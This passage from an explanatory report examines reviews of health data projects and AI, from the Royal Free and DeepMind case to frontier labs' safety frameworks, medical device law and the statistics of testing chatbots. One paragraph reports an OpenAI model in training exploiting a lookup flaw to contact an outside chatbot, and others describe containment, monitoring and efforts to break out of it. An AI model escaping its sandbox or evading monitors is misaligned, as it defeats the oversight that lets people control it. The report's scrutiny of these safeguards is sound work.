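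OpenAI could probably have arranged an outside test of ChatGPT Health without much delay, since the Mount Sinai researchers started and finished their testing within three days. It is less clear that OpenAI would have postponed the launch because of the results. Later research showed how much the failure rate depended on the choice of illnesses and the scoring. The point of no return is also less definite for a chatbot than for a data transfer, because OpenAI can improve the model after release, although this does not help someone who has already followed bad advice.

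OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare breach after discovering it. An incident-reporting plan could have eliminated most of that delay and directed the warning to someone who was expecting it, but only a review before the training run could have prevented the breach.

### Would reviewers have given the right answer?

Reviewers can meet all four conditions and still disagree. Suppose the Royal Free had hired Linklaters in summer 2015, before it sent DeepMind any records. Linklaters would have had the expertise, access to the facts and a client that could still change its plans. In its 2018 audit, Linklaters concluded that a hospital can lawfully use confidential information for testing "provided that it is genuinely necessary for that purpose", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds*. So Linklaters might well have told the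 trust to go ahead, while the National Data Guardian (2018) would have told the trust not to rely on implied consent.

Linklaters might have judged the original project more strictly, because by the time it examined Streams, the trust had improved the contract and started using the app. The campaign group medConfidential complained that the audit excluded problems from before Linklaters' appointment and did not say whether the trust had been justified in collecting 1.6 million records. Both issues were among the most important in the case. Steve Wood, the deputy information commissioner, told Computer Weekly that the ICO could not "endorse a report from a third-party audit" and was seeking its own legal advice on confidentiality.

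Asking the National Data Guardian might not have given the trust a quick answer either. The trust first contacted her office about Streams near the end of May 2016, and in late November it asked when she expected to finish her enquiries. On 16 December, in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), she told the trust that implied consent did not apply and apologised for the delay.

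This took almost seven months. If the trust had asked in July 2015, when its clinicians first approached DeepMind, and had waited as long, the answer would have come about three months after it began sending the records. A question about a planned project might have been simpler to answer, because in 2016 the Guardian was coordinating with two regulators already looking into the matter. But a hospital that wants to follow the rules needs an answer while it is still planning.

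The guidance was poor too, as Denham acknowledged in 2018. A year later, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott called the Royal Free case a "cautionary tale" but said that hospitals and other providers were asking for clearer guidance. She wrote that people were eager to do the right thing but found that "determining what is the right thing isn't always straightforward".

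This is a reasonable defence of the trust's mistake about implied consent, but not of its failure to tell patients. The trust could have told them without first resolving a difficult point of law. By November 2016 it had produced leaflets, posters and a longer set of questions and answers for its website, and was about to publish an animated film. It could have done most of this a year earlier.

### How well do privacy impact assessments work?

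Regulators recommend privacy impact assessments with more confidence than the research supports. In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) searched for studies of how organisations use these assessments in practice. They found 45, only four of them quantitative, and concluded that evidence that the assessments work is lacking. Many of the qualitative studies had weak methods, and some findings contradicted each other.

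In interviews by Wairimu and colleagues, five of the 26 professionals said that organisations often treat an assessment as an afterthought, and one explained that this makes a project harder to change. The GDPR has required assessments for high-risk projects since 2018, but requiring an organisation to write one does not ensure that anyone reads it in time.

Half of the 24 participants who discussed the depth of assessments said they had used or seen lightweight versions, which some described as close to box-ticking. Fourteen participants had developed their own methods, so two assessments of the same project could look very different. One privacy engineer, who had worked on more than 300 assessments, preferred to work out how someone could misuse the data, because the usual assessments were "just not substantial enough".

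Reviewers also struggle to get the facts. One consultant estimated that 99% of organisations assign data protection to a single person. Another said that technology vendors often make their own assessments deliberately vague. This is a particular problem for hospitals, which may need a supplier's help to find out what it does with their data.

Eleven participants said organisations rarely or never consult the people whose data they are assessing. Some clients saw no reason to, and others worried about cost or confidentiality. A few participants used surveys or focus groups, and one had asked people what they thought of health care products.

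One Dutch adviser described a promising alternative, an "umbrella" assessment in which assessors examine a cloud provider on behalf of many organisations, identify the risks they all share, and negotiate with the provider to reduce them. Hospitals that buy the same product could do this too. A small hospital has little influence over Google or Epic, and probably cannot afford to investigate them thoroughly by itself.

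The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks, and about three-quarters worked in Europe, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. The study also did not compare projects with and without assessments. But the participants make their living from this kind of work, so their criticism is more persuasive than it would be from companies that simply dislike the rules.

### DeepMind's independent reviewers

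DeepMind also tried a less conventional kind of review. When it launched its health division in February 2016, it announced a panel of nine independent reviewers. The panel predated the controversy over the Royal Free project, although Research Professional News later described it as a response to concerns about the project. DeepMind was already receiving the records when it announced the panel, so it was too late for the reviewers to assess the transfer beforehand.

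The panel had unusual freedom for one set up by a company. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), members did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, could talk to the press and chose their own experts. They were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for staff and outside advice. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* reports that they spent £59,315 in the first year. Suleyman said he wanted people who could be angry and critical and would "yell at us".

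The panel could not stop a project, though, and it had no role in reviewing the Royal Free. This seriously limited its first report, published in July 2017, two days after the ICO's ruling. The panel called the use of the trust's patient data the most important question it had faced. It commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve, who concluded that DeepMind was only a data processor and found no evidence that DeepMind had breached its contracts or patients' confidence. The panel therefore treated any failure to protect the data during testing as a matter for the trust and declined to comment further.

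medConfidential accused the reviewers of avoiding "all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". This is too harsh, because the ICO also treated DeepMind as a processor, and the panel did criticise the lack of clarity in the 2015 agreement. But the reviewers had given DeepMind a favourable report rather early. In July 2016 the panel's chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, told medConfidential by email that part of their job was to confirm that DeepMind's use of patient data met "the highest ethical and regulatory standards". He added that, from what they had seen so far, they believed DeepMind was willing to "remain within the law". Neither the ICO nor the National Data Guardian had reached a conclusion by then.

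The BBC's *Google NHS deal rebuked again by DeepMind panel* quotes Huppert as saying, after the first report, that DeepMind "would be well-advised to remind partners of their responsibilities". The advice was sensible but would have been more useful in 2015.

The panel did better on matters within DeepMind's control. It hired security testers, who found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. A year later it reported that DeepMind had dealt with them. It also warned that ordinary hospitals would not have the kidney response team that the Royal Free had built around Streams. It pushed DeepMind to involve patients more, and by 2018 it considered public engagement the most improved part of DeepMind's health work.

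The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), set out 12 principles for judging the company, including transparency, evidence of effectiveness and benefits for the people who supply the data. The panel also asked whether DeepMind's health division could resist if Alphabet, the parent company of DeepMind and Google, told it to break a promise. It recommended finding ways to make public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners, even where the commitments were not legally binding.

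The reviewers had already noticed a possible problem with the promise on DeepMind's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". DeepMind's breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers thought there were good security reasons for this, but that some people might see it as a broken promise, so they asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise meant.

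The same report said that, under new terms, panel members would receive £6,157 a year and DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on appointments. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside their annual report. Paying people for substantial work is fair, and a chance to respond can prevent errors. But a company that can veto new reviewers has some control over how critical the panel will be.

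Five months later, on 13 November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. The panel had recognised the risk from DeepMind's owner in time and had known enough to ask the right question, but it could not make DeepMind act on it.

DeepMind said that its health review panel focused too much on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international organisation, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was disbanding the panel. The panel had publicly described its access as "almost unfettered", but Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reports that members had questioned both their access to information and the power of their recommendations.

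## What do frontier labs review before release today?

DeepMind's health panel could criticise the company but could not stop a project. Frontier labs now say their reviews can halt a training run, prevent staff from using a model or delay its release. They designed these reviews mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so a model could pass all of them and still give dangerous medical advice.

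*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, gives one of the fullest descriptions of how a lab reviews its models. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, and says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough.

### Training

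OpenAI relies on containment during training because it does not yet trust alignment (a model behaving as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and monitors all their output. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three barriers: limits on what each model can do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary around the whole system. OpenAI keeps testing these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

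On 20 September, an OpenAI model practising search tasks found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

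OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That alone would not have helped much in September, when most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the problem. The job now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which is the more useful change.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because more capable models can behave in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI's safety cases would concern the training run, unlike those for NHS software, which concern a stated use in patient care.

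### Use by staff

When OpenAI's staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before that, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and whether monitors can tell when it misbehaves. It also replays records of past coding sessions to see how the model would act. Filters block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor the model once staff are using it.

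These tests can miss problems. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused staff access to a model that could work for long periods, after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. It later restored limited access. Monitored use by staff was therefore a valuable test, though risky if the model could affect outsiders. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged OpenAI in its scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), to assess these risks before broad internal use. The process OpenAI described in November puts tests before such use.

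### The release decision

Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, including automated attacks on the model's safeguards, and has outsiders test its most capable models. It publishes results in a "system card", a report on a model's abilities and risks.

Two documents guide OpenAI's release decisions. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties. The second document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or not deploy the model.

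In August, evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks contributed to a two-week pause in some training, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides whether to release a system. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the advisory group. Currently, the leaders who can stop a release are also responsible for the company's commercial success, much as the Royal Free trust was responsible for reviewing a partnership it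 wanted.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar arrangements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the final say to its chief executive and a designated safety officer, and the company publishes Risk Reports explaining its reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, a company governance body must accept a safety case before general release. Google DeepMind has since extended the framework to cover manipulation and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

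After release, OpenAI's investigators look for users attempting cyberattacks, biological misuse or copying of its models. They also look for misbehaviour by the models. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident. If staff disagree about disclosure, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders have begun to examine some of these reviews from inside the labs. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

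Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

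METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had a much broader right for this assessment and could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. This is a reasonable compromise if the evidence is sensitive, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check it.

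Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The organizations each work within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangement also has rules for disputes and conflicts of interest.

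Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to lab staff and has no powers except those Anthropic can take away. The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. Evaluators can still be useful without it. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

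Neither arrangement seems likely to get medical advice checked, because the evaluators mostly study whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would stop them. A model that misjudges an asthma attack may still be following its instructions.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before deploying a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, as the AI news site TensorFeed explains. New York's RAISE Act has similar framework requirements, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

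In the table, "operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, from 10^25 operations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
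| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. The American laws therefore depend more on publicity than on fines.

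Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. No other state had required such audits. But an auditor who checks whether a lab follows its safety framework will have little reason to look at health advice if the framework doesn't cover it.

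### Would these checks catch a health problem?

Suppose a lab trains a model on users' descriptions of their symptoms, and the model then tells a patient having a severe asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow. The table shows how far the checks described above would examine the use of the symptom data and the model's advice.

| Check | The use of health data | The wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Containment during training | Could stop a model from taking outside records, but would not show whether the lab had a right to its training data | No |
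| Monitoring of staff use | Looks for models sending confidential data to the wrong place | No |
| Catastrophic risk assessment before release | No | No |
| Incident response after release | Possibly, after a complaint or leak | Possibly, after a complaint |
| EU incident reporting | Possibly, if the use infringed fundamental rights | Yes, if it led to death or serious harm to health |

The early checks are designed to control what a model does to computer systems, so they would do more to prevent another Medicare breach than to protect a patient who asks a model for advice. They also don't address whether a lab should train on someone's medical history, since a lab could keep that data perfectly secure and still be wrong to use it.

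The release assessment misses bad advice partly because of how it defines severe harm. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". Medical mistakes usually harm people one at a time. For example, suppose 10 million people a year ask a chatbot whether their symptoms can wait. If 1% of them have an emergency, the chatbot wrongly tells 5% of those to wait, and 2% of the people it misdirects die as a result, the number of deaths is:

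10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 100

These figures are invented, but they show how a chatbot could cause twice as many deaths as the threshold without any single incident coming close to it. A lawyer might argue that releasing a faulty model counts as one incident. Even so, medical error is not among the four risk categories OpenAI assesses under this framework.

The EU's rules cover more because they count a single death or serious harm to one person's health as a serious incident. Under the code, a company has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health. The code also asks companies to consider risks beyond the four main categories, including risks to public health. However, companies file incident reports only after the harm, and they may never learn that someone stayed at home because of a chatbot's answer.

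### Health scores in system cards

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included results from HealthBench, a health test the company later used on the model behind ChatGPT Health. On the hardest questions, the main GPT-5 reasoning model scored 46.2%, compared with 31.6% for the earlier o3 model. OpenAI also reported far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations.

A HealthBench score is a share of the available points, so a score of 46.2% does not mean 46.2% of patients got safe advice. Suppose the criteria for an answer about asthma give 10 points for recommending emergency care, and 5 each for asking about inhaler use, explaining the warning signs and using plain language. An answer that meets all but the first criterion gets 15 of 25 points, or 60%, but omits the advice that could save the patient's life. Separate scores for emergencies are therefore more useful than the overall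 score.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no minimum score for HealthBench, so a poor score would not trigger the rule against deployment. OpenAI could still delay or improve the model, and it has a reason to, because publishing a lower score than last time would be embarrassing. By contrast, Astra's cybersecurity rating led to required safeguards. A drop in the health score between two models would inform readers of the system card, who may not include the people asking about their symptoms.

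### Reviews outside the safety frameworks

The labs can fairly reply that they never meant these frameworks to cover everything, and the American laws also define the frameworks around catastrophic risk. A team that knows how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons may know little about asthma, and checking for every possible product fault could distract it from rare but enormous risks. A lab can sensibly give privacy and product safety to other teams.

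OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* briefly describes a separate security and privacy programme aligned with several international standards, including ISO 27701, which covers the management of personal information. Its *Safety* page lists work on violence prevention and protections for teenagers, alongside posts about misaligned models. OpenAI also had hundreds of physicians review its models' health answers, and published results for the version it sells to hospitals.

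Data protection law in the EU and Britain also requires some of this work, through impact assessments. But OpenAI excluded both places from the launch of its health product, and companies generally do not have to publish their assessments.

The public can therefore see more of the labs' reasoning about biological weapons than about health products. Certification to a privacy standard shows that a company has a process for managing personal data, not whether anyone questioned a particular use of medical records. For Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI did not publish the results of its physicians' tests or a failure rate that would have delayed the launch.

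## Do these reviews scale to general-purpose AI?

Measuring a failure rate would have been harder for OpenAI with Health in ChatGPT than for Epic with a sepsis alert. A sepsis alert performs one task, its maker rarely updates it, and a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis. People use a general-purpose model for many tasks, the model may change within weeks, and its developer seldom finds out what happened to the people who used it.

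### What is the system for?

Rules that depend on a stated purpose can be hard to apply to a broad model, as the NHS project Foresight shows. Foresight predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The records contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and medications. The records and the model stayed inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers can analyse data but cannot remove anything without a check.

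GPs had supplied some of the records for Covid research. Foresight's official title, which described a model of "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", fitted that purpose. But the project's entry in a data catalogue run by HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, also mentioned simulating clinical trials and the government's ambition to build "UK Sovereign foundation models".

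Outside advisers had reviewed the programme that included Foresight, but not Foresight itself. According to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025), a group of universities had an umbrella agreement to study Covid and heart disease. NHS Digital's independent advisers examined the agreement repeatedly between June 2020 and November 2022. It let the universities approve individual projects, subject to an oversight committee that included an NHS representative. By April 2025, the committee's list had about 70 projects, and the independent advisers had not reviewed any of them individually.

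The researchers seem to have followed the procedure they were given. King's College London's *AI to predict healthcare needs* describes "rigorous approval processes" involving members of the public, and states that Foresight was restricted to Covid research. But Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs said nobody had told it that the Covid data had gone into an AI model. NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", according to RCGP (2025), and the joint committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office.

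Data protection law still covered the records after they were de-identified. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential, gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. NHS England replaces her name, date of birth and NHS number with a code, but the dates of the three births remain, and probably no other patient has the same three. Anyone who knows those dates could find the rest of her history. The ICO's guidance treats coded records like these as personal data.

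NHS England still listed Foresight as paused in July 2026. The team published a preprint that August but had not submitted the project for fresh approval, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). The group adds that the researchers had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment before the pause, so the preprint contains none. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision, and it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when asked for it (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). A new legal direction in 2026 allowed wider reuse of the GPs' pandemic data, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, so a similar project might now have a sounder basis.

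The advisers who approved a Covid programme in 2020 could not have judged Foresight, a generative model that nobody had yet proposed. Its supporters could say that it did study the pandemic and that its data were better protected than most. But a model that predicts 40,000 kinds of event is useful for much more than Covid, and the researchers hoped to expand it. Nobody compared the project with the original permission until the researchers had trained the model, so the limit on purpose did not protect patients before then.

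NHS England could control who used Foresight, but OpenAI cannot control what people ask ChatGPT. This creates a problem for medical device law, which depends on how the maker intends a product to be used.

The US Congress exempted from medical device law some software that supports clinicians, provided they can check the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. The FDA can infer how a maker intends its software to be used from advertising and other circumstances, not only from a disclaimer. In January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance on wellness products and on tools for clinicians, but it did not create a category for general-purpose chatbots.

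The MHRA set out a similar position in 2023. A language model is likely to be a device if its developer builds, adapts or advertises it for medical purposes, and unlikely to be one if the developer offers it for general use and makes no medical claims. Two companies could therefore offer equally capable models that give the same advice about chest pain, and only the one that advertised the advice would have to follow device law.

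This may change in Britain. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The first recommendation concerns how to decide which AI products are devices and how strictly to regulate them, and the MHRA will begin consulting on it in 2027.

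### How many tests would show that a chatbot is safe?

Suppose testers put n medical questions to a chatbot and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

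By the statisticians' rule of three, if a model makes no serious mistakes in n tests, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 60 clean tests, the rate could be as high as 5%. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, so a model that made no serious mistakes in them could still make one in about every 1,700 conversations.

That is too high for a product used on this scale. With 40 million health conversations a day, even one serious failure in 100,000 would mean 400 failures a day. To rule out a failure rate that high, testers would need about 300,000 tests with no serious failures, as with Pieces Technologies' error rate. If they found one failure, they would need about 474,000 tests in total.

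OpenAI's figure of 40 million almost certainly refers to the people who ask ChatGPT about health each day, in any conversation. Mount Sinai gives it as the number of people using ChatGPT Health each day, which is hard to believe because OpenAI had opened that product only to a small group. The broader meaning would fit OpenAI's other figure of 230 million people a week if each person asked on an average of 1.2 days a week. Because the figure counts people, and each has at least one conversation, 40 million is a cautious estimate of the daily number of conversations.

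Checking 300,000 answers at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 physicians working for a year. A frontier lab could afford that but might not be able to trust the result. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, the answers would include about three real failures. If the physicians wrongly marked one safe answer in 1,000 as dangerous, they would also report about 300 false ones. The dispute over whether the asthma patient in the *Nature Medicine* test needed an emergency room shows how easily doctors can disagree.

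Testers can reduce the number of tests they need by concentrating on emergencies. For example, if 1% of health conversations involve an emergency and all the serious failures occur in those, an overall failure rate of one in 100,000 is the same as one in 1,000 emergencies. About 3,000 tests without a serious failure would rule out a rate that high. They would have to be 3,000 different cases, though, whereas the 64 responses behind the 52% figure came from four vignettes. The cases would also have to resemble the emergencies that people describe to chatbots, and only the labs have the conversations needed to check this.

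### Can reviewers keep up with new models?

The *Nature Medicine* study appeared 47 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which was fast for medical research. Most of that time went to analysis, writing and peer review.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and by 23 July 2026 it was offering GPT-5.6. That is four version steps in about 32 weeks, or one every eight weeks. The table compares that interval with how long various reviews take.

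| Review | Time | OpenAI versions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's testing | 3 days | Fewer than 1 |
| Publication of its results, counted from launch | 47 days | About 1 |
| ICO's reply about a high-risk project | 8 to 14 weeks | 1 to 2 |
| FDA's target for deciding on a new type of lower-risk device | 150 days, excluding time spent waiting for the company | About 3 |
| National Data Guardian's answer on Streams | Almost 7 months | About 4 |
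| Large independent test of Epic's second sepsis model | More than 3 years | About 20 |

A model's version number is a crude measure of change, because some updates hardly affect medical answers and some product changes don't involve a new model. But a review that takes longer than about two months will often describe a model that many users no longer use.

Regulators have started to adapt. The FDA can approve some future changes to an AI device in advance, if the manufacturer describes the changes and how it will test them. The MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on managing such changes, according to Patient Safety Learning. Advance approval should work well for a sepsis model that a hospital retrains every year on new patients, but a developer would probably struggle to describe in advance what a completely new general-purpose model will do differently.

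The speed of releases is also a reason to shorten the reviews rather than abandon them. Once researchers have written a set of cases, they can run it on a new model within days and compare the results with the old model's.

### Who is responsible when the advice is wrong?

Methotrexate, a drug for arthritis and some other conditions, can kill a patient who takes it daily instead of weekly. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, describe a case in which a patient's medication history is incomplete and the pill bottle suggests daily doses. An AI tool accepts the information and recommends an inappropriate prescription. The developer could have trained the model to recognise the danger, and whoever built the tool could have added an automatic check on the dose. The hospital could have required a pharmacist's approval, and the doctor could have noticed the mistake.

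Several people could have prevented the error, which should make the system safer, but each may assume that somebody else has checked. They also have different information. In the table, the deployer is the company that builds the model into a product.

| | Usually knows | Can change | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model | What happened to the patient |
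| Deployer | What instructions and data the product gives the model | The product's checks and warnings | Why the model made a mistake |
| Hospital | Its patients' outcomes and its staff's routines | How staff use the product | When the model has changed |
| User | The patient's situation | Whether to follow the advice | Whether anyone tested a case like this one |

OpenAI both develops and deploys Health in ChatGPT, which makes responsibility simpler to assign. But no hospital oversees the product, so the user is the last check. When a hospital connects ChatGPT to its Epic records, several organisations share control, and an investigator may need logs from all of them.

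The National Commission's call for evidence, which included questions about responsibility and liability, drew 761 responses. Of these, 73% disagreed that current regulations are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who respond to such a call are more likely than others to want change, so this figure does not measure public opinion. *AI in healthcare*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, summarises the main criticism, which is that the rules were designed for devices that stay the same.

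### A new review for new data or a new use

Regulators could require a review whenever a company gives a general-purpose model a new source of health data or offers a new medical use for it, instead of trying to decide what the model is for. OpenAI would have needed three reviews in 2026: in July, when it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation; in September, when it connected hospitals' Epic systems; and in November, when it added agents that can operate health care software. These changes came 40 and 76 days apart, so a regulator that replied in eight weeks could almost have kept up.

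NHS England adopted this kind of review after pausing Foresight. It stopped letting the universities approve their own projects and sent the pending ones to its Advisory Group for Data. According to medConfidential's complaint, the advisers did not support most of these projects, although the programme had already approved them. Although medConfidential is a determined critic of both organisations, it cites NHS England's own minutes. If its account is right, people outside the programme applied a stricter standard than people inside it.

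The advisers can also improve a project without rejecting it. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) describe a meeting where they considered a study of deaths among former professional footballers. They suggested that NHS England link the records itself and first give the researchers only statistics about how well the records matched. At the same meeting, they tried reviewing a project earlier, using a short briefing paper that a university submitted before its full application. The plan was still easy to change when they questioned why the researchers needed so much sensitive data.

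Reviewing about 70 projects separately would have given the committee far more work than reviewing a single agreement, which was a good reason to delegate during the pandemic. A reasonable compromise would be to delegate the review of routine studies and require outside review for anything unusual, such as training a generative model.

Companies might also describe a new use as a small extension of an old one, as the Royal Free trust did when it classed testing as care. The Health Research Authority wants clearer rules on when work with AI counts as research (HRA, 2026). Data access is a more reliable trigger for review, because it is clear whether a product is connected to hospital records. But it would miss cases where people type in their own symptoms, as Scott Winters did.

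### Releasing a product in stages

The National Commission proposed an "L-plate" approach, named after the sign on learner drivers' cars in Britain, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The NHS would use a promising AI tool early, under close supervision, while researchers collected more evidence. The government has agreed to explore the idea.

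The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, is already doing something similar. *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout* (Yesil, 2026) explains that NICE's draft guidance would let hospitals spend two years using five AI tools to read prostate scans while they gather evidence. The tools would act only as second readers, so they would not replace any radiologists, whom the NHS is short of. This limits the benefit, but a mistaken reading is much less dangerous if a radiologist also looks at the scan.

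A chatbot company can limit how many people use a new model instead of supervising its use more closely. For example, it might offer the model to 0.1% of users, who together have 40,000 health conversations a day. After seven and a half days it would have 300,000 conversations. If the model failed seriously once in 10,000 conversations, about four people a day would get dangerous advice, compared with 4,000 a day after a full release. The company would also need a stopping rule, a result that it agrees beforehand will end the trial. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away bad results when it is ready to launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health in stages but published no such rule.

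During a staged release, the company often can't see failures. If someone with a blood clot follows bad advice and stays at home, the company sees only a conversation that ended. With users' permission, it could ask a sample of them a few days later whether they had needed care, but people who became seriously ill would be among the least likely to reply. Early users may also differ from everybody else, for example by being more confident with technology. Staged release is therefore better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones.

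### Automated tests and clinicians' checks

Automated testing is the cheapest way to deal with frequent updates. A lab can run thousands of cases on each new model and have another language model grade the answers, as in HealthBench. Clinicians then check some of the grades. The lab could hold back a model that does worse than the previous one on emergencies, even if its overall score is higher.

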